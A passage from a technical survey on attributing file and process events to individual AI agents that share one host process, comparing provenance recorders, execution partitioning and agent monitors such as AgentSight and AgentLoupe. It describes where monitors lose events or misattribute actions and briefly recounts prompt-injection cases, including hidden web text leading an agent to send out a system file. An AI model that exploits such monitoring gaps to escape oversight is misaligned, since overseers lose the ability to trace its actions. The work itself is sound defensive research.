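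Some local channels also leave gaps in the record. Once two processes have set up shared memory, they can exchange data through it without further system calls. *A Comprehensive Survey on the State-of-the-art Data Provenance Approaches for Security Enforcement* (2021) lists shared memory among the things that collectors limited to system calls miss. CamFlow, a recorder built into the kernel's permission checks, assumes that data always flows between a process and any memory it shares. This avoids missed links but introduces false ones, according to *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, 2018). CamFlow also records each thread separately but treats the process's memory as shared between them, so giving each agent its own thread would not remove the links between agents.

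Even recorders at the kernel's permission checks have missed some data transfers. Houssel and colleagues cite an analysis of Linux 4.3 that found checks missing for some transfers through pipes, sockets and shared memory. Later kernels include only some of the proposed checks. Georget, Jaume and colleagues (2017) add in *Information Flow Tracking for Linux Handling Concurrent System Calls and Shared Memory* that trackers of this type can miss indirect flows when several flows happen at once and involve the same files or other data containers.

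A host program commonly uses a pipe to collect the output of a shell command. If B runs `cat config.env`, the shell's child reads the file and sends the text back to process 4100 through a pipe. *Minding the Gap* (Kimm, Mishra and Sekar, 2026) examined Linux audit data from a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA and found about 2.56 million pipes with no recorded reads or writes, and another 87,313 with only one or the other. One cause is that the software identified pipes by file descriptors, the small numbers a process uses for its open files. A program can duplicate a descriptor under a new number, after which the two ends of a pipe may look unrelated. If this happened in B's case, the graph would have no path from `config.env` back to the agent's process.

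Finally, recorders can lose events under load. Sekar and colleagues tested this with a benchmark that imitates a mail server by rapidly creating and deleting files. CamFlow dropped about 66% of the events they counted, and ProvBPF, a research system based on eBPF, dropped about 98%. Linux's standard audit service, `auditd`, dropped none but made the benchmark run about eight times slower. In later tests by Houssel and colleagues, four systems that build provenance graphs lost 90–100% of events in most workloads. eAudit, a collector developed by Sekar's team, lost none, but it outputs a stream of system calls, so the graph has to be built afterwards.

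These benchmarks make system calls much faster than an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model. CamFlow captured everything once Sekar and colleagues slowed their benchmarks by a factor of 8 to 16, so it may well capture an agent's own file reads. But agents also compile software and run test suites, and a single such command can produce a burst of events in which the important one is lost.

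### Clearing an agent

Process records can clear an agent in two ways, and they make different demands on the recorder.

An investigator may be able to rule out an agent by showing that the event happened in a process the agent could not have influenced. For example, process 4107 wrote `out.patch` at 2.300 seconds. Agent D started after 340 seconds, in a process that did not yet exist at the time of the write, so D did not write the patch. To show this, the investigator doesn't need a complete log of file activity, but does need a reliable order of events, a complete account of where D ran, and the ancestry of the process that wrote the file.

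Ancestry is often missing for processes that were already running when recording began. A process of unknown origin may descend from any host that was running before it, so none of the agents in those hosts can be excluded. In a test by Kimm and colleagues on an active system, eAudit could not identify 75 of 190 processes, mostly because they had started before recording did. Their own system, *Improv*, resolved all 75 by looking up live processes in `/proc`, the directory where Linux publishes process information. The lookup works only while the process exists, and if the original parent has exited, it returns the process that adopted the child.

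The other way to clear an agent is to argue from missing records, for example that D did not read `config.env` because no process that hosted D has a recorded read of it. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the closed-world assumption, under which anything absent from the data is false, with the open-world assumption, under which it is unknown and no question can be answered "no". It also describes a middle position, in which data can be complete for one defined selection of facts despite gaps elsewhere. The investigator can therefore use an incomplete log if there is good reason to believe that it contains, for example, every successful open of `config.env` on this machine during D's lifetime.

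Pasquier and colleagues describe the conditions under which a recorder could support such a belief. It must intercept every relevant event, resist tampering, and be simple enough to verify. How far silence counts in an agent's favour otherwise depends on the loss rate. Suppose the recorder drops a share p of file events at random, reading the file would have produced one event, and the investigator starts with even odds that D read it. If the log contains no such event, the probability that D read the file falls from 50% to p/(1 + p):

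- with 1% loss, to about 1%;
- with 66% loss, to about 40%;
- with 98% loss, to about 49%.

At the loss rates measured for CamFlow and ProvBPF on the mail-server benchmark, an empty log is weak evidence, or almost none, that D did not open the file. Even a perfect log of file opens could show only that D did not open it. D might still have learned the file's contents from a copy or from another agent's message.

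Process records can clear all the agents that share a process, but they can't show which of them caused an event. If a complete record shows that process 4100, its descendants and the tool server never contacted a certain address, then none of agents A, B and C contacted it from this machine. But if 4100 caused an event while all three were running, the record fits both a history in which B was responsible and one in which another agent was. Clearing B but not C requires evidence about what happened inside the process.

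## How have earlier systems divided one process into several subjects?

Investigators had the same problem with web browsers and mail programs long before they had it with AI agents. One browser process can open hundreds of connections, and the kernel's record ties a downloaded file to all of them. Researchers responded with execution partitioning, which splits the process's single node in the provenance graph into several execution units, each with its own reads and writes. If the units match the program's separate tasks, a write depends only on earlier reads in the same unit and on data passed to that unit by others.

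### Loop iterations as units

*High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) describes BEEP, a system that finds the units automatically. In one test, a user kept the Firefox browser and the email program pine open for 29 minutes, visited 11 websites and received 14 emails. One email linked to a malicious page, from which Firefox downloaded a backdoor program. A backward search from the backdoor through the ordinary Linux audit log produced a graph of 354 edges, in which any of 225 connections could have been the source. With BEEP, the graph had 23 edges and led to the right web address and email.

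Simpler methods failed on the same attack. Matching the file write to the connection closest in time would have traced it to Google, and 21 harmless connections were active between the visit to the malicious page and the write. Treating each thread as a separate subject would have lost the link between the page and the file, because the Firefox thread that loads a page queues the download and a different thread writes it to disk. Threads in a pool also serve many unrelated requests in turn, so using one subject per thread would mix those requests. TASER, an earlier system, cuts a run into segments at each socket read. This reduced the graph to 145 edges but also removed the path back to the phishing email.

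BEEP relies on a design common in long-running programs, a loop that waits for an input, processes it and goes back for the next. Lee and colleagues examined 94 long-running Linux programs, 51 servers and 43 with a user interface, and found that all of them spend most of their run in such loops. BEEP treats each iteration as a unit, but one iteration is not always a whole task. In the Apache web server, a listener thread accepts a connection and puts it in an in-memory queue, and a worker thread removes it and answers the request. The request therefore passes through two units, and BEEP has to record the link between them.

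BEEP needs only the compiled program, without its source code. It works as follows:

1. **Training.** BEEP runs the program a few times on typical tasks and records its loops, memory accesses and system calls.
2. **Choosing loops.** It keeps loops in the top two levels of nesting that make system calls for input or output. Of Firefox's 25,564 loops, nine remained.
3. **Finding links between units.** It looks for instructions that pass work through memory. Each request in Apache has its own object in the queue, so an instruction that reads this object shows which two units belong together. BEEP ignores instructions that access the same object in iteration after iteration, as happens with a log buffer, because they would connect every unit to every other.
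4. **Changing the program.** It adds a special system call at the start of each iteration and at the chosen memory accesses. The call is `kill`, which normally sends a signal to a process, with reserved arguments. The Linux audit system records it like any other call.
5. **Analysis.** Starting from a suspicious event, BEEP reads the log backwards and keeps only the units on which the event depends.

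These changes added less than 1.4% to the running time of the test programs. Their logs grew by 12.28% on average. Firefox's log grew by 37.1% because several threads handle each page and each logs its own units. In the attack case studies, the graphs were on average 40.93 times smaller than those from the ordinary audit log. Lee and colleagues also traced 100 randomly chosen files from a day of ordinary use, and those graphs were 13.5 times smaller. The 13.5 figure is a better guide to what investigators could expect, since the researchers designed the attacks to show the problem.

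The running-time figure excludes the slowdown caused by the Linux audit system itself. Ma, Zhang and Xu (2016) found in *ProTracer* that this system could slow programs by as much as 43%. ProTracer replaces it and logs less. When a unit reads a file or receives data, ProTracer tags the unit with that source. It adds a log entry only when the unit writes to disk or sends something, and the entry lists the unit's tags. This produced about 13 MB of log a day, with an average slowdown of under 7% for servers and 5% for other programs. But the log has no separate record of the reads, so an analyst who later finds that the units were badly chosen cannot divide the run differently.

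### Tasks as units

*MPI* (Ma, Zhai and colleagues, 2017) mainly criticizes BEEP's choice of unit. For five minutes of Firefox use, with 11 tabs and 7 websites, BEEP's method produced a graph with thousands of nodes, because scrolling, mouse movements and page timers each ran in their own loop iterations. The file-sharing program Transmission wakes up once a second, so a single download was spread over thousands of units. Training also caused a problem, because the training runs for Firefox had not included the "go back" button, so the chain of events broke at a page where the user had clicked it.

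MPI asks a developer to point out the data structure that represents a task, such as a browser tab. The idea comes from the kernel, which keeps a variable for the process that is now running and a number to identify it. In the text editor Vim, a natural task is the editing of one file. The developer marks two things:

- the variable `curbuf`, which points to the file now being edited (the *indicator*);
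- the file's full path, which distinguishes one file from another (the *identifier*).

The compiler then finds the places where `curbuf` changes and adds code that reports the switch through a special system call. It skips a change if the program cannot make any system call before the next change, since no event would fall between the two changes.

Two more kinds of annotation handle work that crosses from one task to another. A *channel* is a variable through which tasks exchange data, such as Vim's internal clipboard. A *delegator* is a job that one thread gives to another. When a Firefox tab requests a page, the request object inherits the tab's identity. A worker thread that takes the request from its queue works under that identity until it takes another request. This solves the thread-pool problem, as long as the developer has marked the right kind of object.

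A few annotations cover a large program. Firefox, with about 8 million lines of code, needed 36, from which the compiler found 6,867 places to add code. Vim needed 8 for 878 places. Ma and colleagues report that their own trial runs reached less than 20% of such places, so a method based on training would have missed many. A tool that ranks likely data structures put the right one first in 36 of 46 cases and in the top three in all 46. Even with this tool, choosing the annotations took minutes to hours.

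MPI added less to logs than BEEP did. On the Linux audit system, MPI added 18.20% to Firefox's log, compared with BEEP's 42.16%, and 0.12% to Transmission's, compared with 18.41%. Most programs ran less than 1% slower with MPI. Across 13 attacks from earlier research, MPI's graphs had on average 83% as many edges as graphs from loop-based units. This advantage was more modest because the attacks had simple paths that BEEP already traced well.

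The stronger argument for annotations is that they let an analyst choose the subject. In one case, a misconfigured file server exposed classified files to many users. BEEP treated each command as a unit, so its graph had 962 nodes. MPI's graph had 224 nodes with one unit per connection and 78 with one unit per user. An administrator can use the smallest graph to find out which users saw the files, even if a user connected from several addresses.

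*autoMPI* (Alhanahnah, Ma and colleagues, 2022) automated part of the developer's work by comparing trial runs and analysing the source code to find the indicator and identifier variables. In tests, it found every required variable, usually in about 16 seconds, but roughly a quarter of its suggestions were wrong (72.5% precision). It works on C and C++ programs and does not automate the choice of delegators.

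*ProPatrol* (Milajerdi, Eshete and colleagues, 2018) leaves the program unchanged and detects switches between tasks from patterns in the audit log. For example, the email program Thunderbird keeps all messages in one file, so the position of a read shows which email the user has opened. ProPatrol assigns everything that follows to that email until the user opens another. It found the source of all five simulated attacks, with less than 2% overhead. The method assumes that only one task is active at a time, which is reasonable for a person reading email, but agents B and C in the constructed run take turns within milliseconds, often without any file access that would identify them.

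### Subjects inside the kernel

Partitioning changes what appears in the log, but the kernel still manages one process. Some operating systems researchers changed the kernel instead, for reasons unrelated to provenance. In *Resource containers*, Banga, Druschel and Mogul (1999) wanted to let web servers control how much processor time each client used. They observed that a process both protected one program's memory from others and served as the unit for which the kernel tracked resource use. When a server handles thousands of connections in one process, tracking resource use requires a unit smaller than the process.

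A resource container is an account of resource use that is separate from the process. A server creates a container for each connection, tells the kernel which container its thread's work belongs to, and updates this setting when the thread switches to another connection. The server can also pass a container to another process that does part of the work, such as generating a page, so one account can cover work in several processes. Creating a new container for every request left the server's throughput effectively unchanged.

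If each container represented an agent, the kernel could track which agent the process was hosting at any moment, but only if the host program changed the setting each time it switched agents. Containers also do not separate memory, so two agents could exchange text without the kernel detecting it.

*Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System* (Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues, 2005) describes a prototype operating system that separates memory by dividing a server into event processes, one for each user. Event processes share the program's code and initial data, but the kernel gives each one a private copy of any memory page it changes. Messages arrive at numbered ports, and the kernel runs the event process that owns the port, so the server doesn't have to report the switch. An event process takes 44 bytes of kernel memory, compared with 320 for an ordinary Asbestos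 process, and a test web server needed about 1.5 pages of memory per user in total.

If each agent were an event process, agent A could not pass B an instruction through a queue in shared memory and would have to send a message, which the kernel could record. But event processes share one flow of execution, so if one waits for a message in the middle of its work, the whole process stops. An agent would therefore have to save its state and yield every time it queried the model. Coroutines already do something similar, but developers would have to rewrite the host program around this pattern.

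### The right unit for an agent

If an agent host uses Python's `asyncio`, one pass of its event loop can run both B and C, and BEEP would then treat them as one subject. The loop otherwise seems well suited to BEEP, since it waits for an input, processes it and waits again.

Smaller units create a worse problem. Suppose BEEP treated each step of each task as a unit. B reads `notes.txt` in one step, at 1.210 seconds, and starts the shell in a later one, at 1.900 seconds. The two steps are connected only through B's `history`, the list in memory that holds its conversation. BEEP would probably miss this connection, because it ignores instructions that access the same object in several iterations. B's `history` is accessed this way, so BEEP would treat it like a log buffer. Lee and colleagues argue that overly small units do little harm because BEEP will find the memory links between them,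 but that probably doesn't hold in this case.

The choice of unit therefore determines which files `out.patch` appears to depend on. B wrote the patch from `notes.txt` and never saw `config.env`, so only the last row is right:

| Unit | Files linked to `out.patch` |
|---|---|
| Whole process | `notes.txt` and `config.env` |
| One pass of the event loop, ignoring links through `history` | neither |
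| One pass of the event loop, including links through `history` | both, if B and C read their files in the same pass |
| One agent instance | `notes.txt` |

BEEP would also have trouble finding the event loop. It examines the compiled program, which here is the Python interpreter, but the standard `asyncio` event loop is written in Python. The loops in the compiled program belong to the interpreter and run whatever Python code it is given.

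An annotated agent object avoids these problems. MPI's four kinds of annotation have fairly direct counterparts in a host program for agents:

| Annotation | Example in Vim or Firefox | Counterpart for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The file now being edited | A variable that holds the agent now running |
| Identifier | The file's full path | The agent instance's ID |
| Channel | Vim's clipboard | The queue through which A instructs B |
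| Delegator | A page request sent to another thread | A file read or tool call sent to a pool thread |

The channel row is as important as the first two. Without it, the graph would separate B from C but lose whatever A sent to B. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for agents, lists messages between agents among the things older provenance models do not fully capture.

Developers could not run MPI on an existing agent host without changes. MPI's compiler translates source code to machine code, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot find units within dynamic code such as JavaScript. For a Python host, the annotations would have to act on the Python program itself. Many such programs also lack the first item in the table. Each coroutine has its own local variables, so the program may never store the current agent's name in one place. A developer would have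 to add a variable for the name and update it each time an agent resumes.

MPI would still record some events incompletely. It keeps one current unit for each thread and each way of dividing the run, so it would attribute an HTTP/2 `write` shared by B and C to only one agent.

*Agent-Warden* (2026), a system for monitoring agents, tracks processes and files, including short-lived child processes that may continue after the application's own trace ends. Its overhead is 0.2–3.5%. Tracking at this level covers the shell that B starts but cannot, by itself, distinguish B from C inside process 4100.

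*AgentLoupe* (2026) uses a smaller unit, the single interaction with a model, and connects kernel events to the interaction that led to them. Its main example is an attack in which an agent writes a malicious script and an entry in the system's schedule. Up to an hour later, the scheduler runs the script, which opens a connection to the attacker. The scheduler is not a child of the agent's process, so this activity can be traced back to the agent through the files it wrote but not through parent links. Labelling events by interaction could identify an agent instance if the application also recorded which instance made each model call.

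### Dependence through the model's context

BEEP and MPI both assume that a program's tasks are mostly independent. This is often true of agent instances, but not of the successive steps of one agent. In a case from Lee and colleagues that illustrates the difference, an attacker edited the file in which the `bash` shell keeps its command history. Every shell the user opened afterwards read this file on starting, so the ordinary audit log connected all the user's later commands to the attack, in a graph of 2,135 edges. BEEP reduced the graph to 4 edges, which was correct because the old commands in the file had no effect on what the user typed next.

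An agent may also read a file when it starts, such as a list of project instructions. The text stays in its context, so an instruction that an attacker added to the file can affect the agent's hundredth command as easily as its first. The agent loop passes BEEP's tests for a unit loop, but dividing it into iterations would remove the links that an investigator needs to trace this attack.

Keeping all the links can also leave many false ones. An agent might read one file and then write another, 100 times in a row, with each write using only the file read just before it. About 98% of the possible links would then be false, as with the worker process that served 100 agents in turn. Good units would remove the false links between the worker's agents, but within one agent an analyst cannot safely remove any link based on timing, because all the earlier files may still be in the context.

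The same problem arises in information-flow control, which attaches labels such as "secret" to data and restricts where the labelled data may go. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), the basic method gives a model's response the labels of every message and tool description in the prompt. The paper calls this sound but possibly too conservative. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that if each output carries the labels of all its inputs, every piece of data soon carries every label, and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

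One response is to use more agents and give each a smaller context. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that this reduces the spread of labels, but the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. A team of 20 agents has 190 possible pairs. Dividing the work this way helps provenance only if the agents pass on less than they read. If a sub-agent copies a whole file into its report, any agent that uses the report also depends on that file.

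Other methods try to narrow the links inside a single context:

- **Regenerating the response.** *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes earlier work by Siddiqui and colleagues, who identify the messages that influenced a response and then have the model produce it again from those messages alone. The new response is about as useful and can carry fewer labels. This has to happen during the run, so it doesn't help an investigator with a log of a run that didn't use it.
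- **Recording the source of each argument.** *Agent-Sentry* (2026) builds a graph in which each argument of a tool call is linked to the user's prompt or to the earlier calls that supplied its value. It treats a source that it cannot identify as hostile.
- **Matching exact values.** *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) links an earlier tool output to a later call if a web address, file name or similar string appears in exactly one output and again in the call's arguments.
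- **Scoring confidence.** *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) gives each label a score from 0 to 1 for how confident the system is that the data came from a given source.

Matching values is the easiest of these methods to apply to an old log, but it misses many dependencies. If B reads `notes.txt` and writes a patch in its own words, the two may share no strings. An attacker's instruction can also change which tool the agent calls without supplying any of the arguments. Nor does a match prove dependency. The paper on memory retrieval describes its links as reuse of a value, "not demonstrated causal dependency". *Agent libOS* (2026) describes an agent runtime whose records show which model call led to which tool call and system event, but the paper makes no claim about whether a particular piece of text caused the model's decision.

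A provenance graph for agents therefore needs to distinguish links of different quality. *GRADE* (2026) proposes marking each link between an agent's steps according to whether the system observed it, the application disclosed it, or the analyst assumed it. In the constructed run, the kernel observed process 4107 writing `out.patch`. The link between B and the shell it started would be disclosed if the host program had reported it. The link from `notes.txt` to the contents of the patch would be assumed, because it is inferred from the file being in B's context when B asked for the command.

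## Can an outside observer work out which agent acted?

Dividing a process into units, as BEEP and MPI do, requires changing the program, which investigators can't always do, for example when the agent is closed-source. Four recent systems monitor agents without changing their code: AgentSight (Zheng and colleagues), *AgentLoupe*, *Agent-Warden* and *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen). They can often connect a process to the agent software that started it, and some can connect it to a particular model response or tool call. But none of the four papers measures how often its system picks the right agent when several share a process, and the published designs suggest that mistakes could be common in a busy team.

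### Reading an agent's name in its model traffic

An agent's requests to its model contain more information about the agent than the kernel's record does. AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to the encryption library's `SSL_write` and `SSL_read` functions inside the process to copy prompts before encryption and responses after decryption. AgentLoupe uses the same technique.

An observer of Claude Code's traffic can read which agent sent a request. According to Anthropic, each request from an in-process subagent or teammate has a header (a labelled field ahead of the main content) called `X-Claude-Code-Agent-Id`. If another agent started the sender, a second header contains that agent's ID. Companies can use these headers to divide the cost of model calls among agents. Investigators can use them to learn which agent instance contacted the model and which agent delegated to it, neither of which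 the kernel records. The phrase "in-process subagent" also suggests that at least some of Claude Code's ordinary subagents share the main process, a point on which the unofficial guides disagree.

Anthropic describes another header that lists the names and durations of the tool calls that ran before the request. Claude Code sends it by default when it connects directly to Anthropic's servers. An observer could compare these durations with process lifetimes. In the constructed run, shell 4107 ran for 410 milliseconds and C's sandbox call took almost eight seconds. If the host had been Claude Code, the next requests from B and C would have listed tool calls of roughly those lengths, respectively. All these headers come from the agent's own software, so an observer who uses them partly relies on the program under investigation.

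Other agents send less. NVIDIA's *Session IDs*, part of the documentation for the model-serving software Dynamo, lists the headers that Dynamo recognises from three coding agents. Dynamo reads a session ID and a parent ID from OpenCode, but only a session ID from Codex. *Grouping requests into conversations using an API gateway* is a feature request on the Cursor code editor's forum for agent IDs to be included in requests to custom servers. This suggests that Cursor didn't send them at the time.

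Without such headers, an observer could still group many requests by their content. Codex repeats the accumulated conversation in every request, so two requests that begin with the same long history probably come from the same agent instance. This method would fail just after someone copies a conversation, because both copies have the same history. It would also be harder to use after the program shortens a conversation.

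Some traffic is also hard to read. Claude Code contains its own copy of the encryption library, so an observer has to find the right functions inside the program file. According to AgentSight's current documentation, the tool does this automatically when it launches the agent. It cannot trace Cursor through eBPF and instead reads the session files that the editor saves. AgentSight's companion library, *agent-session*, uses similar files from Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to match a tree of processes to a session. The library's documentation describes no way to match a process to one sub-agent within the session.

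An observer who knows which agent sent each request still has to determine which agent opened a file or started a process. The model's response may have contained the instruction for the action, but the kernel's record of the action doesn't refer to that response.

### Matching responses to events

Zheng and colleagues designed AgentSight to make this connection with three kinds of evidence:

- **Ancestry.** AgentSight follows the processes that descend from the agent's host process and discards events from other processes.
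- **Time.** It looks for events that closely follow a model response, using a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments.** It looks for a file name, web address or command from the response in the system calls that follow.

A second language model then reads the combined record and judges whether the agent's behaviour looks suspicious.

Suppose that in the constructed run, B's model asks to read `notes.txt` and C's model asks to read `config.env` at almost the same time. Ancestry leads only to process 4100, which both agents share. Time doesn't distinguish the agents either, because the two files were opened 6 milliseconds apart. The arguments, here the file names, would distinguish them as long as each name appears in only one response. Arguments are the most useful of the three when agents share a process, but they fail when two agents work on the same file or when a program opens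 a file that no response mentioned.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slowed Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with and without monitoring. It added 3.4% to the time for studying a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling a repository, an average of 2.9%. They also tested it on an attack in which hidden text on a web page led an agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and its second model identified the attack.

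That attack involved only one agent, so an observer could not have attributed it to the wrong one. The test with six Claude Code subagents is closer to the problem of telling agents apart, but it produced no figure for attribution accuracy.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how often time alone would leave more than one candidate. It is an inference from AgentSight's published design, not a test of the software. Suppose n agents each receive model responses at random, independently of each other, at an average rate of r per second. One of them acts within w seconds of its own response. The chance that a particular other agent received no response in that window is exp(−rw), and the chance that none of the other n − 1 agents did is exp(−(n − 1)rw). The probability that at least one other agent's response falls in the window is therefore:

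P = 1 − exp(−(n − 1)rw)

If each agent receives one response every 10 seconds on average, r is 0.1, and the results for the two ends of AgentSight's range are:

| Agents | 100 ms window | 500 ms window |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 5% |
| 6 | 5% | 22% |
| 20 | 17% | 61% |

The table gives the chances of ambiguity. An observer with two candidates may still identify the right one by finding a file name that appears in only one response. However, real agents don't work independently. If an orchestrator starts six sub-agents at once, their first responses may arrive close together, which would make collisions more frequent than in the table.

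A shorter window would reduce collisions. At 10 milliseconds, the figure for six agents falls to 0.5%. But an action that waits for the user's permission or for a free worker thread would often fall outside it, leaving the observer with no match or a wrong one.

### Evidence from web services

Engineers who trace requests through microservices, the small networked programs that make up many web applications, have a similar problem and have measured it. A service may handle hundreds of requests at once and call other services for each one. To trace one request, engineers need to know which outgoing calls it caused.

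Phan, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *CrossTrace* that two existing eBPF tools, DeepFlow and Grafana Beyla, treat work on the same thread as part of the same request. This often fails in programs that use virtual threads, many of which can share one kernel thread, as coroutines can. CrossTrace matches calls to requests using delays instead of thread IDs. It starts with requests that have one clearly best match, uses them to estimate how long each step usually takes, and then assigns the remaining calls to the requests they fit best.

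Phan and colleagues tested CrossTrace on 10,000 requests. They had recorded the requests separately, so they knew the right match for each call, and then shifted the times to make the requests overlap. With 250 to 500 requests at once, CrossTrace matched 98% correctly. Above 1,000, it was right more than 90% of the time for one service and 88% for another. Choosing the call closest in time became much less accurate as the load increased. In about 60% of CrossTrace's errors, the true match looked less likely than the one it chose, so a more thorough search would not have corrected them.

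This is good evidence that timing can separate tasks that share a thread, but the percentages probably don't apply to agents. CrossTrace requires an advance list of the calls a request triggers, in order. Phan and colleagues tested it on a hotel-booking service, which follows much the same steps each time. An agent's model chooses the next step during the run, so no such list exists.

The test would transfer well to AI agents. Researchers could record several agents one at a time, overlap the recordings, and count how often an observer names the right agent. They would also need to run some agents together in one process, because overlapping the recordings would not reproduce shared connections or messages between agents.

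### Labels that travel with files and processes

AgentSight's time window cannot connect a response to something that happens hours later. AgentLoupe instead attaches a numbered label to the kernel objects involved, and later events receive the label from those objects. The *AgentLoupe* paper describes these steps:

1. When a process sends a new, independent prompt, AgentLoupe gives a new label to the thread that sent it and to the encrypted connection.
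2. A child process or thread inherits its parent's label.
3. When a labelled process writes a file, the file receives the label. A process that later opens the file receives the label from it.
4. A message sent through a socket passes the sender's label to the receiver.

To limit the spread of labels, AgentLoupe never replaces a newer label with an older one, or a label from one session with a label from another. It still records each rejected transfer, so an investigator can see that one chain of events may have influenced the other.

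Averaged over five runs, AgentLoupe added 4.5% to the time taken to study a repository, 8.0% to writing code and 7.7% to compiling software. AgentSight added 1.7% to 4.5% in the same tests. Most of the time AgentLoupe added to compilation came from passing labels, since compiling with label passing turned off took about as long as with no monitoring.

The paper also includes two case studies: the scheduled attack described earlier, and a case in which one session followed an instruction that an earlier session had left in a file. AgentLoupe found the original model interaction in both. Neither case involved a team of agents competing for the same thread, and the paper acknowledges that the rates of false and missed links are unmeasured. The paper argues that AgentSight would miss both connections because of its design, but leaves a side-by-side test of such cases to future work.

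### When one agent's label replaces another's

AgentLoupe's labels could be wrong for agents that share a thread. The following example is an inference from the published design, with invented times and labels. Agents A and B both run on the only thread of process 4100:

| Time | Event | Label on the thread |
|---|---|---|
| 10.00 | A sends a prompt | 7 |
| 11.00 | B sends a prompt | 8 |
| 14.00 | A's response arrives and requests a shell command | 8 |
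| 14.01 | 4100 starts process 4115 to run A's command | 8 |
| 14.30 | 4115 writes `report.txt` | 8 |

Process 4115 inherits label 8 from the thread, although A requested the command, and `report.txt` then receives label 8 from the process. If another program opens the file the next day, it also receives B's label, so one mistake can affect a long series of later events. The safeguard against older labels could make the mistake harder to correct, because if A reads a file with label 7, that label cannot replace the thread's label 8.

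The earlier formula gives the chance of this, where w is now the time A waits for its model and r is the rate at which each agent sends prompts. In the example, A waits 4 seconds. If every request relabels the thread and each agent sends one every 10 seconds on average, the chance that another agent's prompt replaces A's label is 33% with two agents and 86% with six. The model's response time matters more here than AgentSight's half-second window because the thread can lose the right label at any point while A waits.

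AgentLoupe may not relabel the thread that often. The paper says only that a new, independent prompt receives a new label. In one of its case studies, a single chain contains five model interactions, so follow-up requests evidently keep the chain's label. If a sub-agent's first prompt counts as independent and follow-ups don't change the thread's label, the thread would keep the label of whichever agent started most recently. If a sub-agent's prompts don't count as independent, A and B would have the same label.

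Relabelling the thread with the encrypted connection's label when a response arrives would not reliably fix this. It would help if each agent had its own connection, but an event loop can read the responses for A and B before it resumes either agent, which would leave the thread with the label of the response it read last. With HTTP/2, both agents' responses may also arrive over the same connection.

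Worker threads could cause another error. A worker inherits a label when the program creates it, but it later receives jobs through a queue in memory, and AgentLoupe's published rules don't pass a label with those jobs. A worker that started while label 7 was current could therefore attach that label to a file that B asked to write several minutes later. Like thread IDs, the labels should be much more reliable if each agent has its own thread.

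### A marker for any agent

*Agent-Warden* describes a single yes-or-no marker that means an event has some connection to a monitored agent. The marker doesn't identify which agent, so the system avoids attributing the event to the wrong one. A child process inherits the marker from its parent. A file receives it when a marked process writes to the file, and a process receives it by reading a marked file. When a child exits, Agent-Warden also records a link back to the parent, even if the parent didn't use the child's output.

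All threads in a process share one marker, so moving agents to separate threads would not distinguish them. The marker also does not distinguish agents in different processes, although the process numbers in the resulting graph may. An investigator can use the marker to tell that `out.patch` came from agent software rather than from an unrelated program, which is enough to identify the agent if only one was running on the machine.

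In a prepared test, a script started by an agent wrote a temporary file, another process renamed it, and an independent program later read it. Agent-Warden reconstructed the full chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of its two methods for storing markers and two types of processor. The expected graph was the same every time, so this is evidence that the software applies its rules reliably, not a measure of accuracy on an agent's unpredictable work. Its overhead of 0.2–3.5% comes from a synthetic workload that repeatedly started processes and handled files.

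The marker can spread too far. If a backup program reads one file written by an agent, Agent-Warden marks the backup program and its later writes. Agent-Warden also doesn't follow data through pipes or network sockets, so it would fail to mark the tool server 4200 after a request from process 4100. Markers on files can disappear when the computer restarts or when the kernel removes the file's record from memory.

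### Refusing an ambiguous match

*ExecWeave* tries to name the agent but makes no match if the evidence fits more than one process. It is only partly an outside observer, because it gets the names of agents and their tool calls from records made by the agent's software. It obtains these through existing hooks, saved transcripts or adapters, and its collector separately records what processes do. Wong and Chen describe an optional rule for matching a command in the first record to a process in the second:

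1. Start the search at the time when the agent's software reported the command.
2. End it after three seconds by default, or earlier if the tool call finishes or an agent reports another command.
3. Find every process that started or loaded a new program in that interval and whose program name or arguments fit the command.
4. If exactly one process fits, link the tool call to it. Otherwise, make no link.

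*ExecWeave* labels the result as an inference, not as proof that the tool call caused the process to start. It also gives each match a score from 0.80 to 0.95 that describes the type of evidence. The score is not a probability, and *ExecWeave* doesn't use it to choose between candidates.

In an invented example of how the rule could apply to two agents, B and C both run the testing program `pytest`. The agent software reports B's command at 20.000 seconds and C's at 20.004. B's process starts at 20.030 and C's at 20.035, and both run for several seconds. The search for B's process ends when C's command is reported, before either process has started, so it finds nothing. The search for C's process finds both. *ExecWeave* makes no link in either case.

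In this example, the rule gives no answer when the record is complete. If the collector misses C's process, however, the search for C finds only B's, and *ExecWeave* would link C's tool call to B's process. Because of this false uniqueness, described earlier, an investigator could blame C for a file that B's tests changed.

Wong and Chen tested *ExecWeave* on artificial event records, including cases where several processes fitted a command. *ExecWeave* made no match in those cases, while a version that always chose the nearest process made false links. A much simpler rule, based only on the program's path, performed as well as the full method in these tests. The results therefore support leaving ambiguous cases unmatched, but not the extra complexity of the matching rule.

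*ExecWeave*'s snapshot collector can miss processes, and not only very short ones. With a snapshot every half second, it detected 13 of 30 processes that lasted about a quarter of a second. It also increased the median running time of three test workloads by 62% to 409%, with the largest increase for a job that normally took less than a tenth of a second. *ExecWeave* can use a Linux system-call tracer instead, but Wong and Chen don't include a controlled comparison of its overhead.

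A better collector would reduce false matches, but it still couldn't distinguish between agents that share a host process. In Wong and Chen's AutoGen run, all three agents were connected to the same process. If that process opens a file itself, the command rule has no new process to match, so any of the three agents could be responsible.

### The constructed run under each system

The table applies the four published designs to three actions that agent B causes. It assumes that monitoring begins with process 4100 and that the researchers haven't added other sources of information. In the third action, considered earlier, the tool server reads a file to answer B's request.

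| System | 4100 reads `notes.txt` | 4107 writes `out.patch` | 4200 reads a file for B |
|---|---|---|---|
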